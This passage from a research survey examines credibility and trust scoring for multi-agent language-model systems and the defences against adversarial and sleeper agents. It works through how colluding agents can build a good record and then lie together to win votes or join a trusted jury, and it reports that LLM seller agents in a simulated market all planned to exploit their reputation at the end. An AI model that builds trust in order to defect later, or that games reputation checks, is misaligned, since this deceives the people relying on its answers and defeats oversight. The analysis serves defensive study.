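Here $r$ is a reward between −1 and 1 for the group's final answer, $c$ is the agent's share of the responsibility for that answer, and $\eta$ controls how quickly scores change. In most tests, a language model judge estimated both $r$ and $c$. A coordinating model received each agent's score when it combined the answers.

When three of five agents were adversaries, credibility scoring raised the accuracy of groups of Qwen agents on school mathematics problems from 65% to 75.5%. A plain majority vote did better on these problems. The adversaries were small models told to introduce subtle errors, and they sometimes ended up supporting the right answer, which real colluders would avoid.

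The scores kept accuracy near 31% on multiple-choice questions about mathematics and statistics, with anywhere from one to four adversaries among five agents. Ebrahimi and colleagues present this as evidence of stability, but the accuracy was low. The questions have four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The system also depended heavily on the judge. When a small Llama model replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, accuracy on the school mathematics problems fell by 54%. Even GPT-4o mini judged programming problems poorly, and the system answered 12% to 16% of them correctly after discussion, compared with 32% for a single agent before discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if a judge is strong enough to avoid these problems, it might be better to give the judge the task.

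A manager can decide how much to trust each agent without a judge if it has questions with known answers. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), each agent first answers warm-up questions, and its trust weight is the square of its accuracy, so an agent that is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 0.64. One version then freezes the weights, and another keeps updating them on a random 20% of the real questions. Frozen weights offer no protection against an agent that answers the warm-up questions honestly and lies afterwards. With random checks, a single lie has an 80% chance of going unnoticed, but ten lies on different questions have only an 11% chance of all going unnoticed.

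Colluders can exploit any credibility system by behaving well until an important task arrives. Suppose six of ten agents are colluders that have answered honestly so far, and all ten have equal weight. When the colluders start lying together, they win a weighted vote by six to four. If each lie is discovered afterwards and reduces their weight by a tenth, they lose the fifth vote, but by then they have won four, and an attacker may need only one false decision.

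*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against such sleeper agents. An agent's trust is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, where $\alpha$ grows by one for each safe message in an ordinary context and $\beta$ grows by a much larger amount for each unsafe one. The system isolates an agent whose trust falls below a threshold, such as 0.3, and replaces it with a fresh copy. In tests on programming tasks, it blocked more than 86% of malicious actions.

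A long good record can still protect a sleeper. Suppose it has sent 100 safe messages, and an unsafe message counts 20 times as much as a safe one. Its trust is still 0.83 after one violation and falls below 0.3 only after 12. The designer can avoid this by letting old evidence expire or by limiting how much trust an agent can accumulate, but then honest agents that make occasional mistakes also lose trust faster.

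DynaTrust uses agents' records and also screens messages before agents act on them. A jury of trusted agents votes on suspicious messages, with each vote weighted by the juror's trust and self-reported confidence. Sleepers with good records can therefore join the jury and claim to be certain, much like the adversary that defeated CP-WBFT. The tests drew their malicious actions from a collection of openly harmful requests, which are easier to recognise than a subtle error in a program.

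Agents may exploit their reputation even when nobody tells them to. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), language model agents acted as sellers in a simulated market where buyers could rely only on reputation. Every seller planned to exploit its reputation near the end of the simulation, when it had little left to lose. A manager can reduce this incentive by not announcing which task is last and by requiring a separate check for unusually valuable tasks.

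Hardware can provide evidence about an agent that doesn't depend on its past behaviour. In *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) use a protected part of a client's computer to sign a report on the training process. The server accepts an update only if the report shows that the client ran the agreed program on unaltered data. A similar report could show that an agent runs the agreed model with the agreed instructions. This would stop an attacker from secretly substituting its own model, but an agent that passes this check could still follow hidden instructions in a document it reads.
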